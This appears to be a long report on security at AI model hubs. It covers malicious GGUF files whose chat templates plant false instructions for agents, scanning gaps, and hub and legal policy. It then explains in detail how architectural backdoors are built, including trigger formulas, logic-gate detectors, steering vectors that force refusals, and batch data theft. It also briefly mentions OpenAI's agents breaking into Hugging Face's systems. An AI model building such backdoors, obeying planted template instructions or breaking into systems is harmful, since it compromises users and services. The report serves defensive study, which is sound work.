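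ThreatRoundup reports that, in the researcher's own tests, antivirus programs and pickle scanners raised no alert on the live files. Hugging Face uses its own combination of scanners, so these results don't establish which labels the hub was displaying at the time.

The tools could be expected to miss these files. A GGUF file contains no pickle data for a pickle scanner to read. Mir2k compressed one copy of the malware, which removed the patterns that antivirus programs look for. It put half a megabyte of filler after the other copy, so a tool that read only the last few kilobytes would find nothing suspicious. The instructions in the templates were ordinary text. If Hugging Face does skip files over 2 GB, the scan probably also excluded the more popular Mir2k model, which had nine billion weights.

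The title of Düzgün's report calls the downloads "victims", which overstates the evidence. He acknowledges in the text that Hugging Face counts downloads, not people. The two Mir2k models accounted for 1,946 of the downloads, and copies from before 26 November lacked the command. Even after that date, loading the file did not infect a computer unless the user ran the command or, with the timdedid models, gave an agent permission to run commands and the model followed the false instruction. Cornelißen notes that the number of infected computers is unknown.

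Düzgün found five malicious repositories among 226,310, or about one in 45,000. This rate covers only malicious GGUF models, not all malware on Hugging Face. It excludes pickle files and repositories with malware in their loading code, such as the fake Qwen2 models. It is also one researcher's result with his own new tool, gguf-radar. Other people can confirm that the five repositories were malicious, but they would have to repeat the search by another method to learn how many the tool missed. The tool parsed 572,184 chat templates, and its rules may have missed a harmful one.

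The scan could not count weight backdoors. Düzgün's tool checks the template and the places in a GGUF file that can hold hidden extra data. It can also build a clean copy of a file, but it leaves the weights unchanged. If someone converted a model with a weight backdoor to GGUF, the tool would find nothing wrong, and the clean copy would still contain the backdoor.

Hugging Face acted quickly after the report came out. All five repositories were still online on 27 November, but Faisal reported on 28 November that the company had disabled them for breaking its content policy. By then they had been downloaded 2,807 times. Cornelißen confirmed on 29 November that all five remained disabled.

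A copy of one timdedid model was still available that day in the public library of Ollama, a program for running models on one's own computer. Cornelißen identified it without downloading it, by comparing the SHA-256 hash in Ollama's records with the hash of the malicious file. The page showed 173 downloads. Members of the public can publish models on both Ollama and Hugging Face, and a takedown on one site does not remove copies on the other. But once someone has identified a malicious file, any hub can easily search for exact copies by hash.

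### How far the charge of "no precautions" holds

Hugging Face scans uploads for malware with several tools, displays the results and removes malicious repositories. Its weak point is the time between upload and takedown, when users can download a malicious repository thousands of times with only a label to warn them, or no label if the scanners miss it.

The charge applies much more to ModelScope and OpenCSG, at least on the evidence from October 2025. Anyone could publish on either hub, and neither documented scanning uploads. PyTorch Hub does prompt users to decide whether to trust the code, but gives no information about what the code does. Users of these hubs have to do most of what Hugging Face does automatically themselves, starting with scanning the files for malware.

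At OpenMMLab, maintainers read each proposed change, called a pull request, before they accept it. They can stop a bad contribution before anyone downloads it, whereas on Hugging Face a file can be visible while its scan is still running. Siddiq and colleagues call OpenMMLab's approach "verify-first". They found no documented malware scanning at OpenMMLab and no warnings for users, so the hub's safety depends heavily on how carefully the maintainers read.

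A maintainer can see that a Python file opens a network connection, but nobody can tell what a model will do by reading its weights. A contributor who submitted clean code with backdoored weights could therefore pass OpenMMLab's review, and OpenMMLab, like the other four hubs, documents no test for such weights. The code scanner that Siddiq and colleagues used also flagged some of the reviewed code for loading pickle files unsafely.

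OpenMMLab's maintainers were responsible for only 16 repositories and added none in the three years to September 2025. In April 2025, Hugging Face gained 4,898 repositories with custom code, an average of more than 160 a day.

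## Why hubs do not require more

Siddiq and colleagues consider OpenMMLab's practice of manual review impractical for Hugging Face, which gains thousands of models a day. But volume doesn't explain why the hub still accepts pickle files, since software could reject them automatically. Hugging Face has publicly defended its choices on file formats, open publishing and false alarms. Outsiders have inferred other reasons, such as the cost of testing and a lack of pressure on hubs to do more.

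### Old formats and custom code

In April 2024 the security company Wiz warned that attackers could use malicious pickle models to reach other customers' data on shared AI services. SC Media's *Private AI models, customer data at risk to cross-tenant attacks* reported that the flaw could affect thousands of Hugging Face customers. Hugging Face fixed the problem and explained that it had considered banning pickle or doing nothing, but would allow the format "for now" and reduce the risk through scanning, warnings and safetensors. Many people still used pickle, often for tests or other low-risk work, and a ban would have disrupted them.

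This reason has weakened since 2024 because safetensors is now the hub's standard format. A ban on new pickle uploads would also leave existing models available. Hugging Face said in 2024 that it might soon stop supporting pickle, yet Ali found malicious pickle files on the hub two years later.

A hub could instead accept pickle files only if every function they import is on an approved list. Trail of Bits examined files from the most-downloaded models on Hugging Face and found that most import the same few functions. It built a list of harmless imports from 3,000 files and tested a scanner that flags anything else. The scanner caught every malicious file and passed 99% of the clean ones. However, Trail of Bits had made the malicious files itself by adding payloads to clean ones, so the test is weak evidence of how the scanner would handle files designed to get past the list. Checkmarx's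 *Free Hugs What to Be Wary of in Hugging Face Part 4* argues that a safe list could not keep up with the functions that models need.

Custom code is harder to ban than pickle because some models can't run without it. Siddiq and colleagues point out that if publishers couldn't supply the code for a new design, every user would have to rewrite that part of the network. Few models need custom code, but some of the newest designs do.

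Developers can reduce this need by adding the code for a new design to the Transformers library, where its maintainers review it. Users often ask for this in the discussions that Siddiq and colleagues studied. Adding the code takes time, though, and researchers want to share a model as soon as they finish it. A hub or library could also run custom code in a sandbox, an environment isolated from the rest of the computer. Some developers already struggle to run models that need custom code on commercial services that restrict it, so a sandbox would probably break some harmless models too.

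### Open publishing

Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of public policy, said the hub has to be permissive towards its contributors, in an interview reported by Clubic's *Hugging Face : les cyberattaques pourraient menacer les IA open source*. Hubs could let only verified members publish, but this would make it harder for independent researchers and hobbyists to take part. She fears that repeated attacks will force open platforms to restrict access. ReversingLabs also says that accepting pickle files only from trusted sources would conflict with the idea of an open platform.

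An open hub leaves more of the checking to the user. Hugging Face's guide to pickle scanning says users are responsible for checking whether a file is safe, and calls the company's lists of safe and unsafe imports a best effort. Digregorio and colleagues found that many hubs and frameworks shift responsibility to users in this way.

Leaving the decision to users is reasonable only if they can make it well. Many misunderstand what `trust_remote_code` does, and none can tell from a weights file whether it contains a backdoor. A hub can also let anyone publish while restricting what they publish. Under a rule against new pickle files, a hobbyist would have to convert a file but not prove their identity.

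### False alarms

Hugging Face uses JFrog's scanner partly to reduce false alarms. JFrog said the hub's existing scanners produced so many that people might start ignoring the alerts, an argument that benefits JFrog. In the forum thread *Unsafe classification and false-positive*, a user complained that the hub had wrongly marked a model from CIRCL, a computer-security centre in Luxembourg, as unsafe. The user did not know how to appeal. The reply quoted the guide's statement about user responsibility and its instruction to send an email.

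Scanning produces many alerts. By April 2025, Protect AI had scanned 1.41 million repositories and found unsafe or suspicious issues in 51,700 models, according to figures cited by Digregorio and colleagues. That is nearly 4% of the repositories if each model had its own. The figures don't show how many of these models were malicious.

False alarms would be a much bigger problem for a backdoor detector, because backdoored models are probably rare. Suppose 100 of the 3,273,389 public repositories that Düzgün counted contained a backdoor, and a hub's detector caught all 100 but wrongly flagged 1% of clean models. Trail of Bits measured the same false alarm rate for its pickle scanner, although that tool looks for malware rather than backdoors.

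The detector would wrongly flag 1% of the 3,273,289 clean repositories, or about 32,733. It would therefore raise about 32,833 alarms, of which only 100, or about 0.3%, would be right. If each alarm took an hour to investigate, one specialist would need about 18 years to check them all.

In general, the share of alarms that are right is

sb / (sb + f(n − b))

where n is the number of repositories and b is the number with a backdoor. The detector catches a share s of the backdoored models and wrongly flags a share f of the clean ones. For half of the alarms to be right in this example, the detector could wrongly flag only about one clean model in 33,000.

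Nobody knows how many models on Hugging Face contain backdoors, so the figure of 100 is an assumption. The table shows how the result changes with a different number of backdoored models, a second test or a narrower search. Each test is assumed to catch every backdoor within its scope and wrongly flag 1% of clean models, unless the row gives a different rate.

| Assumption | Backdoored models flagged | Clean models flagged | Share of alarms that are right |
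|---|---|---|---|
| One test, 100 backdoored models | 100 | 32,733 | 0.3% |
| One test, 10,000 backdoored models | 10,000 | 32,634 | 23% |
| A second, independent test of every flagged model | 100 | 327 | 23% |
| A second test that wrongly flags half of the first test's false alarms | 100 | 16,366 | 0.6% |
| One test of the 36,697 repositories with custom code, if 50 of the 100 are there | 50 | 366 | 12% |

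A second test helps greatly if its mistakes are unrelated to the first test's. If both detectors tended to flag unusual but harmless weights, they would often flag the same clean models, and most of the benefit would be lost.

A narrower search reduces the work, but it increases the share of correct alarms only if backdoors are more common in the chosen group. Searching only repositories with custom code makes sense for finding backdoors in Python model definitions. In the example, the hub would have fewer than 400 false alarms to investigate but would miss the 50 backdoored models in other repositories. Real detectors also miss some backdoors, so the results in every row of the table would be worse in practice.

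The calculation is a good argument against labelling or removing models based on one backdoor test. It is a weaker argument against running the test, because a hub could use the results privately to choose models for closer study.

### The cost of testing

Automatic checks that only read files can cover a whole hub, as Düzgün's scan did. Testing behaviour costs more because the hub has to run each model. If a test took ten minutes on one graphics processor, testing all 3,273,389 repositories once would keep about 62 processors busy for a year. A company of Hugging Face's size could probably afford this. If the test took ten hours, the hub would need about 3,700 processors for a year. The hub would also have to repeat the test whenever a publisher changed the weights. Protect AI had scanned 4.47 million model versions in 1.41 million repositories, about three per repository.

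Cost alone can't explain why hubs test no models for backdoors, because they could start with the few thousand most downloaded models and skip exact copies of weights they had already tested.

### The lack of a test for backdoors

A requirement works best when a publisher can tell in advance whether a model meets it. A hub can state exactly what counts as a valid safetensors file or signature. No comparable standard exists for a model without backdoors, because no practical test covers every possible input. If a hub required models to pass a particular detector, an attacker could run the detector before uploading and adjust the backdoor until the model passed.

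However, hubs already use imperfect tests for malware. Antivirus programs miss some malicious files but still make attacks harder, and a basic backdoor test could do the same. Hubs could also require publishers to name the model they started from and describe their training data, which would help investigators even though publishers could lie. Even without a backdoor test, hubs could adopt stricter rules on file formats and login security, which software can enforce.

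### What the law requires

European Union law places most security duties on the people who make or sell a product, and few on a site that hosts it. The Cyber Resilience Act, a 2024 regulation on software and connected devices, requires manufacturers to report vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting. This duty began on 11 September 2026, and most others begin on 11 December 2027. From that later date, a company that builds a downloaded component into its product will have to take care that the component doesn't weaken the product's security.

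According to the Act's preamble, hosting software on an open repository doesn't in itself count as making it available on the market. A hub may still have duties for software it develops or supplies commercially. The Act defines software as computer code, so it's unclear whether the Act covers a file of weights on its own.

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, also focuses on developers. Developers of general-purpose models must provide technical documentation to regulators and to companies that build on the models. The Act exempts developers from this requirement if they release a model under a free and open licence and publish its weights and design, but they must still follow copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. The exemption doesn't apply to the most capable models, which the Act treats as a systemic risk. Developers must test these models for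 weaknesses.

None of these rules requires a hub to search for backdoors. The AI Act addresses poisoned pre-trained components in its rules for high-risk systems, such as those employers use to select job applicants. Those rules place the duty on the provider of the finished system, and they don't apply yet.

The Digital Services Act, which covers online services in general, gives hubs more direct duties. A host must let people report illegal content and can become liable if it knows about such content and doesn't act quickly. But the Act rules out any general duty to monitor what users upload. In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act generally prevents courts from treating a website as the publisher of its users' posts. These laws give a hub more reason to respond to complaints than to look for problems itself. Hubs can still scan uploads, and the Digital Services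 Act specifically protects hosts that search for illegal content in good faith.

### Commercial pressure and NVIDIA's purchase

Siddiq and colleagues suggest that people are slow to adopt safer formats partly because of habit and weak incentives. A hub can change its rules quickly when its income is at risk. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports that Civitai, a site for sharing AI models, banned models of real people under pressure from payment processors. Users then moved thousands of these models to Hugging Face. The dispute was about sexual images made without consent, but a hub that introduced strict security rules could lose users in the same way.

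Companies also press hubs to improve security, but large customers have less reason to demand that a hub block files for everyone if they can pay for their own protection. JFrog, for example, sells a service that blocks downloads of models it considers high-risk. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, the hub launched Nightwatch, a paid service described in Clubic's *Après l'attaque par des agents IA, Hugging Face a lancé un redoutable*. Nightwatch alerts companies to suspicious activity in their accounts, such as someone copying private repositories with a stolen access key, but it does not test public models for backdoors.

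NVIDIA's planned purchase of Hugging Face has not led to any announced change in the hub's upload rules. Huang (2026), who runs NVIDIA, announced the agreement on 3 September in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*. He promised that the hub would remain open to every model builder and said that NVIDIA could help improve its safety and model evaluation, but he gave no details of new checks.

Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face is also unfinished. Asianet Newsable's *The OpenAI Agent Breach That Led To Nvidia's $13B Hugging Face Deal* reports that the companies expect to complete it in the first half of 2027 if regulators approve. In December 2026, Jeff Boudier, Hugging Face's head of product and growth, told Clubic that the purchase changed nothing for users.

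### What package registries do differently

PyPI and npm, its counterpart for JavaScript packages, also let strangers publish code but have introduced stricter security measures. Some of these would work equally well for models.

Since January 2024, PyPI has required everyone who manages a package to use two-factor login, which asks for a second proof of identity besides a password. npm first required it of the maintainers of its most popular packages. Clubic also reports that GitHub, which runs npm, has revoked old access tokens and limited how long new ones last. Hugging Face offers and recommends two-factor login, and could require it without changing the models. This would make it harder to take over a trusted publisher's account, but it would not have stopped the fake Privacy Filter, whose publisher used a different account from OpenAI's.

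Both registries also support provenance records, which link a package to its source code and the automated process that built it. A reader can inspect the code and often repeat the build in minutes. These records would be useful for a model's loading code and for conversions such as quantization, where the original weights are available. They're less useful for training, which can take weeks and may use private data. A record can identify the training job, but it doesn't show whether someone poisoned the data.

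PyPI can also quarantine a suspicious package. People can't install it while staff investigate, and they can restore the package if the report was wrong. A model hub could do the same for suspected malware, because an investigator can usually confirm the problem by examining the code. Quarantine would have been useful for the five repositories in Düzgün's report, which were still available the day after his scan. It would work less well for a suspected backdoor in the weights, because staff who couldn't find a trigger would have no clear point at which to declare the model safe.

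### Should hubs block files by default?

Hugging Face labels suspicious files but still lets people download them. Siddiq and colleagues want hubs to enforce isolation for custom code and stricter checks at upload. Blocking suspicious files would protect people who never see the warning on a model's page. It would also make the publisher and the hub responsible for resolving warnings, and they know more about the file than most users do.

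The main argument against blocking is that scanners make mistakes. CIRCL's model remained available despite its warning, but a block would have cut off its users until someone answered the appeal. Security researchers also need to share dangerous files to test their tools, and Hugging Face links to a repository of them to demonstrate JFrog's scanner. Blocking might also lead people to assume every file they can download is safe, adding to the overconfidence that Digregorio and colleagues found.

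A hub could respond to different alarms in different ways. It could block exact copies of known malware but give approved researchers access to them. It could also hold each new file for the few minutes that its first scan usually takes. When a scan result is less certain, the loading software could stop and ask the user to confirm, so that even people who never visit the model's page would see the warning. These rules would catch more malware without closing the hub to unknown publishers. Automatically blocking models flagged for backdoors would be much harder to justify, because a detector with the error rate in the example would block more than 300 clean models for each backdoored one.

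## How a backdoor can be written into a model definition

A detector that examines only the weights will miss a backdoor elsewhere. *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* (Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues, 2022) showed how to build one into a network's structure, so that it works whatever values the weights have.

The attacker is assumed to have little power. They write the model definition using only common components, such as pooling and addition. They can't run other code on the user's machine or control the weights after the user receives the model. Isolating the model from the rest of the computer would not stop the attack, because the attack takes place inside the calculation that the user wants to run.

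### A second path through the network

An image-recognition network passes a picture through a series of layers. The early layers pick out simple features such as edges, the later ones combine them, and the last ones score each possible answer. Most layers use learned weights, so their output depends on the network's training.

The researchers explained their design with AlexNet, a well-known network from 2012, which they adapted to pictures of 32 by 32 pixels. AlexNet has a pooling step between its image-processing layers and its final decision layers. This step has no weights. It shrinks the results to a grid of fixed size by averaging neighbouring values. The attacker replaces it with a version that does the same job and three other things:

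1. It receives the original picture through an extra connection that bypasses the learned layers.
2. It applies a fixed formula, the trigger detector, to the picture.
3. It adds the detector's result to the normal result of the pooling step.

If h is the normal result, x is the picture and d is the detector, the decision layers receive

h + d(x)

On an ordinary picture, d(x) is close to zero and the network behaves almost as it would without the change. When the trigger is present, d(x) is large enough to outweigh h, so the decision layers receive about the same numbers whatever the picture shows.

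The detector needs the original picture because its pixels don't depend on training. The attacker doesn't know what the weights will be, so after several learned layers, the trigger could have turned into almost any set of numbers. Even two training runs on the same data can put the same learned feature in different places.

The detector also has to stay near zero on clean pictures, both to keep the network accurate and so that training doesn't counteract it. Training changes the weights to reduce errors. If the detector often fired on clean training pictures, it would cause errors, and training could adjust the weights to cancel it, for example so that the network computes the same quantity and subtracts it.

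### A worked detector

The simplest detector in the paper looks for a block of nine white pixels, three by three. Pixel values run from −1 for black to 1 for white. For each value x, the detector first calculates

(e^x − 1)^10

where e is the constant 2.718. The power of ten separates white from nearly everything else:

| Pixel | x | Result |
|---|---|---|
| White | 1 | about 224 |
| Nearly white | 0.9 | about 44 |
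| Light grey | 0.5 | about 0.013 |
| Mid-grey | 0 | 0 |
| Black | −1 | about 0.010 |

For a white pixel, e^x − 1 is 1.718, which grows quickly when multiplied by itself. For a light grey pixel, it is 0.649, which shrinks because it is less than 1.

Single white pixels are common in photographs, so the detector then replaces each result with the smallest one in the three-by-three block around it. The smallest result is 224 if all nine pixels are white, but only 0.013 if one of them is light grey. Finally, the detector averages its results down to the same grid as the normal results and adds them to those results.

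This version is triggered too easily, because any larger white area, such as an overexposed sky, also contains blocks of nine white pixels. In a colour picture, the detector treats red, green and blue separately and keeps the largest result, so a block of pure red should trigger it too. Bober-Irizar and colleagues called this version naive and used a better one in their main experiments.

The better detector detects white and black pixels close together, as in a small checkerboard. It runs one calculation that responds to white and another that responds to black, averages each over a three-by-three block, and multiplies the two averages. With the simple detector's constants, a checkerboard of five white and four black pixels gives averages of about 125 and 100, and a product of about 12,400. An all-white block gives 224 and 0.010, and a product of about 2.3. The averages don't depend on how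 the pixels are arranged, so a sharp edge between pure white and pure black would also produce a large value. Such edges are presumably rare enough in small photographs for the backdoor to survive training.

Each operation in the detector is ordinary network arithmetic. Networks commonly use exponentials to turn scores into probabilities, pooling to shrink their results, and addition to merge two paths. The detector doesn't open a file, contact a server or contain an "if" statement. The harm comes only from how the operations are combined and from the extra connection that gives the detector access to the picture.

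### Results on clean and triggered pictures

The researchers also tested the checkerboard version in VGG-11, another standard image network, on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes such as frogs and cars. They put the checkerboard in the bottom left corner of each test picture. They compared it with two weight backdoors. One used poisoned training data, as in Gu and colleagues' traffic-sign attack. In the other, called Handcrafted, the attacker edits a trained network's weights directly.

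| Network | Accuracy on clean pictures | Accuracy with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 81.4% | 77.8% |
| Poisoned training data | 81.2% | 10.1% |
| Handcrafted weights | 77.0% | 19.6% |
| Architectural backdoor | 80.2% | 10.0% |

The architectural backdoor makes the network give the same answer for nearly every picture that contains the trigger. That answer is right for one class in ten, so accuracy is 10%, the same as random guessing would give. On clean pictures, the backdoor lowered accuracy by 1.2 percentage points.

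These figures are the attacker's best case. The researchers trained each type of network 50 times and, among the networks that scored at least 75% on clean pictures, reported the one whose accuracy fell most when the trigger was present. An attacker could select a model the same way before publishing it, but couldn't choose the result if a user retrained it.

### Results after retraining

The weight backdoors worked as well as the architectural one when the user ran the network as published, but not when the user trained it again. In one experiment, the attacker published a network for German traffic signs, and the user fine-tuned it on a smaller set of Belgian ones. The Handcrafted backdoor disappeared after one pass through the new data, and the poisoned-data backdoor faded gradually. The architectural backdoor still worked after fine-tuning. The published curves show only one example of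 each attack.

Gu and colleagues' backdoor had partly survived retraining on Swedish signs, probably because they left the layers that recognised the yellow square unchanged.

In a harder test, Bober-Irizar and colleagues threw away all the attacker's weights, started again from random ones and trained on clean data. They used three sets of pictures (celebrity faces, CIFAR-10 and German traffic signs) and trained each type of network 50 times. On the faces, the networks that had contained weight backdoors were no more sensitive to the trigger than a network that had never had a backdoor. In the networks with the architectural backdoor, the trigger still reduced accuracy to the level of random guessing. With the checkerboard added, one retrained network identified photographs of four actors as Will Smith, each time with 100% confidence.

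The backdoor made that network somewhat worse on clean faces. The modified network recognised Jim Parsons in one photograph with 37% confidence, compared with 91% for an unmodified network. A careful user might notice such a drop in performance, but many harmless changes can also cause one.

The weight backdoors disappeared because the user had deleted the weights that contained them. The new weights could have learned to cancel the architectural backdoor if the detector had fired often enough during training, but they did not. The experiment assumes that the user keeps the attacker's definition. Retraining with a clean definition of the same network would remove both kinds of backdoor.

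### Requirements and limits

The basic version makes the network give wrong answers, but the attacker can't choose which ones. The decision layers treat all classes alike until training gives them different weights. The class that a large added value favours, Will Smith in this case, therefore depends on chance differences between training runs, and the attacker can't predict it.

The researchers wrote in 2022 that an attacker could not choose the answer with this design, but they revised that in the conference version of the paper (Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023). They connected the detector to a single output of the network, and after retraining from scratch, the trigger produced whichever class they had chosen every time. However, this gives the network an unusual last layer, which a reviewer can spot more easily. If the user trains the network for a new task, the attacker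 also has to guess which class the user will assign to that output.

The detector must work without learned weights, because retraining would change them. The backdoor also needs a direct path from the picture to a late layer. When the researchers placed the detector deeper in the network, where it received the output of learned layers, it consistently failed after retraining. They suggested that users could therefore reject any model definition with such a direct path.

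The researchers also expected their small, fixed checkerboard to fail against defences that look for a suspicious patch in each picture and remove it before the network processes the picture. An attacker could get round these defences with a trigger spread thinly across the whole picture.

The researchers also tried to generate backdoored networks automatically, using DARTS, a program that searches for good network designs. They rewarded it for designs that did worse when the trigger was present. The designs it found were only slightly sensitive to the trigger, and fine-tuning removed that sensitivity within a few passes through the data. The exceptions relied on pixel values that can't occur in a normal picture. This is some evidence that a strong architectural backdoor is unlikely to arise by chance, although the researchers attributed the weak results to the narrow range of designs that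 DARTS could consider.

### Detectors for any trigger

Two years later, Langford, Shumailov and colleagues, a team that overlapped with the first, removed most of these limits in *Architectural Neural Backdoors from First Principles* (2024). They criticised the original detector because it responded only to checkerboards, leaked small values on clean pictures and sometimes lost its effect during training. They replaced it with logic gates, the simple yes-or-no operations used to build computer chips.

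A NAND gate takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and gives 0 only if both are 1. A network can calculate this with subtraction and the sign function, which gives 1 for any positive number and 0 for zero:

NAND(a, b) = sign(2 − a − b)

If both inputs are 0, the formula takes the sign of 2, which is 1. If only one is 1, it takes the sign of 1, which is also 1. If both are 1, it takes the sign of 0, which is 0. These outputs match those of a NAND gate. Engineers can build every other logic gate from NAND gates, so a chain of them can test an input for any fixed pattern of yes-or-no features.

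The formula contains no weights, so training can't change it. It is also one of many ways to build a NAND gate. Langford and colleagues searched at random through combinations of four common operations and found 1,067 that work exactly and 7,709 that come close.

With a detector that gives exactly 1 when the trigger is present and 0 otherwise, it's possible to prove that the backdoor survives any retraining. Suppose f(x) is the list of scores from the clean network. The attacker publishes

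f*(x) = f(x) × (1 − d(x))

On a clean input, d(x) is 0 and the scores stay the same. When the trigger is present, d(x) is 1 and every score becomes 0, whatever the weights are. Training can't correct this even if the user's data contains the trigger. Training traces each error back through the network to the weights that caused it, and the multiplication by zero stops the error from reaching them. The proof holds only while the user keeps the definition unchanged.

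A trigger detector written into the model definition doesn't change the weights. In an experiment, clean and backdoored networks trained from the same random starting point ended up with weights that matched bit for bit. Inspecting the weights alone therefore can't reveal the backdoor.

An attacker can also add the backdoor to a network that someone else has already trained. The team loaded the weights of a clean ResNet-18, a common image network, into nine backdoored definitions. The clean network's accuracy was 92.96%. Eight of the backdoored versions scored between 92.96% and 93.06%, and the ninth, which had one of the least exact detectors, scored 90.76%.

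An attacker could use this to make a version of the malicious fork described earlier on a hub, with a backdoored model definition in place of the payload. The copy would give the same results as the original on any ordinary test, and checking only the weights file's hash would not reveal the change.

### Twelve variants

Langford and colleagues sorted architectural backdoors by three choices that the attacker makes. The detector can either calculate what it needs from the input or compare the input with constants stored in the definition. The trigger can force a chosen answer or just cause errors. The attacker also has to choose how the detector's signal travels to the place where it does harm:

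- On a separate path, the signal bypasses the rest of the network, as in the design from 2022.
- On a shared path, the detector changes the data near the start, and the signal travels through the normal layers.
- On an interleaved path, the signal leaves and rejoins the normal layers several times, and several partial detectors have to fire.

The team built all twelve combinations of two kinds of detector, two aims and three routes, and tested them on CIFAR-10. Each one worked every time the trigger was present and did not reduce accuracy on clean pictures. Ten of them needed between 6 and 22 extra lines of code, and the other two needed more than 100. Eleven slowed the network by 3.5% to 8%. The twelfth, which used a shared path to force a chosen answer, made it about 115 times slower, which a user would almost certainly notice.

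The claim that the detectors work for any trigger is supported more by the logic of the gates than by these tests, which all used the checkerboard for comparison with earlier work. The paper gives the example of a driver who wants to avoid a number-plate camera on a private road. The driver publishes a plate-reading model that reports the wrong number when a certain sticker is next to the plate. A detector that checks individual pixels for exact values might well fail here, because light, distance and angle change the pixels in every photograph. Gu and colleagues' weight backdoor did recognise a real Post-it note in a photograph, perhaps because the network had learned the trigger from many varied examples.

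The team also relaxed the requirement for a path from the original picture. A detector can read any data whose meaning the attacker knows in advance, including the output of layers that the user doesn't retrain, since their weights stay as the attacker left them, and the network's final scores. In one example, the backdoor sits at the end of the network and fires when the scores suggest that the picture has something in common with three particular classes.

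The backdoor still depends on the attacker's planned pattern reaching the detector, which gives the user a partial defence. Langford and colleagues put a small layer with learned weights before the network and another after it. The first layer slightly transforms every picture, which changes the pattern before it reaches the detector. In their tests, this disrupted the backdoors with a minor loss of accuracy. The backdoor stays in the network, but the attacker no longer knows what will trigger it. The user has to train the extra layers, which people who only want to run a finished model seldom do.

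### Language models

A language model receives its input as tokens, which are words or pieces of words that each have a number. A backdoor can detect a trigger much more easily in tokens than in a photograph. A token's number either matches the one the attacker chose or differs by at least 1, whereas the pixel values in a photograph change with the lighting.

Briglia, Maljkovic and colleagues (2026), in *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering*, used this for models that work with both pictures and text. Their backdoor changes the numbers that one internal layer passes to the next. If h is the layer's normal output, the modified model passes on

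h + T(x) × s

where T(x) is 1 if the trigger token appears anywhere in the text and 0 if it doesn't. The steering vector, s, is a stored list of numbers that pushes the model towards a certain behaviour. To find it, the attacker runs the model on two small sets of prompts, for example some that it refuses to answer and some that it answers normally, and takes the difference between the layer's average outputs. Other researchers had already found that adding such a difference can make a language model refuse harmless requests.

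In the first test, the trigger made the models refuse to answer ordinary questions about pictures. Qwen3-VL refused every time on both question sets, and LLaVA-1.5, an older model, refused 98.7% and 99.8% of the time. Their accuracy without the trigger did not change. With other vectors, the same models described harmful pictures as harmless and identified other makes of car as BMWs.

The trigger in the refusal test was the word "image", which many people would type when asking about a picture. A real backdoor with this trigger would soon attract complaints. For models that generate pictures, the researchers chose a less noticeable trigger, a Cyrillic letter that looks like the Latin "o". When everyday captions contained this letter, a second model classified 91.4% of the pictures from FLUX as violent, compared with none when the letter was absent. For the older Stable Diffusion 2.1, the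 figure was 27.0%.

Steering had worse side effects in a test of picture search. The trigger was meant to bring up more pictures of women, and it raised their share of top results from 15.2% to 65.1%. But the search put the right picture first only 11.7% of the time, down from 34.8%. Someone who used the trigger word by chance could notice the much worse results.

This backdoor depends more on the weights than the earlier ones do. Briglia and colleagues argue that ordinary fine-tuning leaves the token detector unchanged, because it has no weights to train. But the steering vector has its intended effect only in combination with what the model's layers have learned. If the model were retrained from scratch, the same vector would probably push it in some arbitrary direction. This may not matter to the attacker, since few people can afford to retrain a large language model from scratch. The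 vector is also stored with the weights, so adding it would change the weights file's hash.

The attacker could publish the modified definition as custom code on Hugging Face, where it would run after the user turned on `trust_remote_code`. Microsoft and Salesforce have both published models that need this setting, so a request to turn it on doesn't look unusual. The attacker could also distribute the definition in a software package advertised as offering a faster version of a popular model.

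A backdoor in a model that many people use could also affect users who never type the trigger. Companies that run large models usually process several customers' requests together in a batch to save time. The calculations for each request should stay separate. *Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation* (2025) describes model definitions that break this separation, so that an attacker who sends a request in the same batch can read another customer's answer, overwrite it or subtly change it. The earlier backdoors only changed the answer to an input that contained the trigger, whereas this one can leak private data to an attacker who has no access to the company's network.

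### Definitions stored as graphs

A publisher can also supply the definition as a stored graph, using a format such as ONNX or TensorFlow's own. Developers often export a finished network to ONNX so that other software can run it without the original code.

Suppose a user downloads a definition in Python, trains the network on their own data and exports it to ONNX. If the Python file also contained code to steal passwords, the exported graph would not include that code, because ONNX has no operation for it. The graph would still include an architectural backdoor, which consists of the same kinds of operations as the rest of the network. Langford and colleagues designed their backdoors for this situation and used only operations that a graph can store. They report that the original design from 2022 relied on some operations that ONNX did not support.

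In a graph, the white-block detector would be a short chain of operations (an exponential, a subtraction, a power, some pooling and an addition), with one extra connection linking it to the picture. An attacker who has only the exported file can add such a chain directly, without the original code or any training.

The backdoor can also enter during export. "ImpNet: Imperceptible and blackbox-undetectable backdoors in compiled neural networks" describes an attack in which a malicious compiler (the program that turns a network into instructions for a particular processor) inserts the detector. The backdoor exists only in the compiled version, so a user who reviews the Python definition or the trained weights would find nothing wrong. The compiled program is also as accurate as it should be on normal inputs. The same problem arises on hubs when someone converts another publisher's model to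 a new format.

Whether a publisher can supply an architectural backdoor therefore depends on where the model definition comes from, and only partly on the file format.

| What the user loads | Source of the definition | Can the publisher add an architectural backdoor? |
|---|---|---|
| Safetensors weights for a design built into Transformers | The Transformers library | No |
| Safetensors weights with custom code | The publisher's Python files | Yes |
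| A GGUF file run with llama.cpp | The llama.cpp program | No |
| An ONNX file or a saved TensorFlow graph | The graph in the file | Yes |

In the two rows marked "No", an attacker would have to change the library or program, or persuade the user to install an altered copy, to put a backdoor in the model definition. The weights could still contain a backdoor in all four cases. The risk in the last row is easy to overlook because an ONNX file runs without `trust_remote_code`.

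## Why general code scanners do not flag a backdoor

When a publisher supplies the model definition as Python, a cautious user might scan it before loading the model. Widely used code scanners such as Bandit, Semgrep and CodeQL search source code for known dangerous patterns without running it. They can find code that would let an attacker take over the computer, but an architectural backdoor contains none of the patterns they search for.

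### How the three scanners work

Bandit, a scanner for Python, turns each file into a syntax tree, which records every function call, assignment and comparison in the file and how they fit together. It then runs tests on the tree. Many of these compare the name of a called function with a list of dangerous ones, such as `eval` and `exec`, which run text as code, and `pickle.load`. Others check for outdated cryptography, passwords written into the code and unsafe temporary files.

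Semgrep searches source code for patterns that look like code. For example, the pattern `subprocess.run($CMD, shell=True)` matches any call that starts a program this way, because `$CMD` can stand for anything. These patterns are easy to write, so people have published rules for many languages and libraries. Trail of Bits offers a set that includes rules for machine-learning code.

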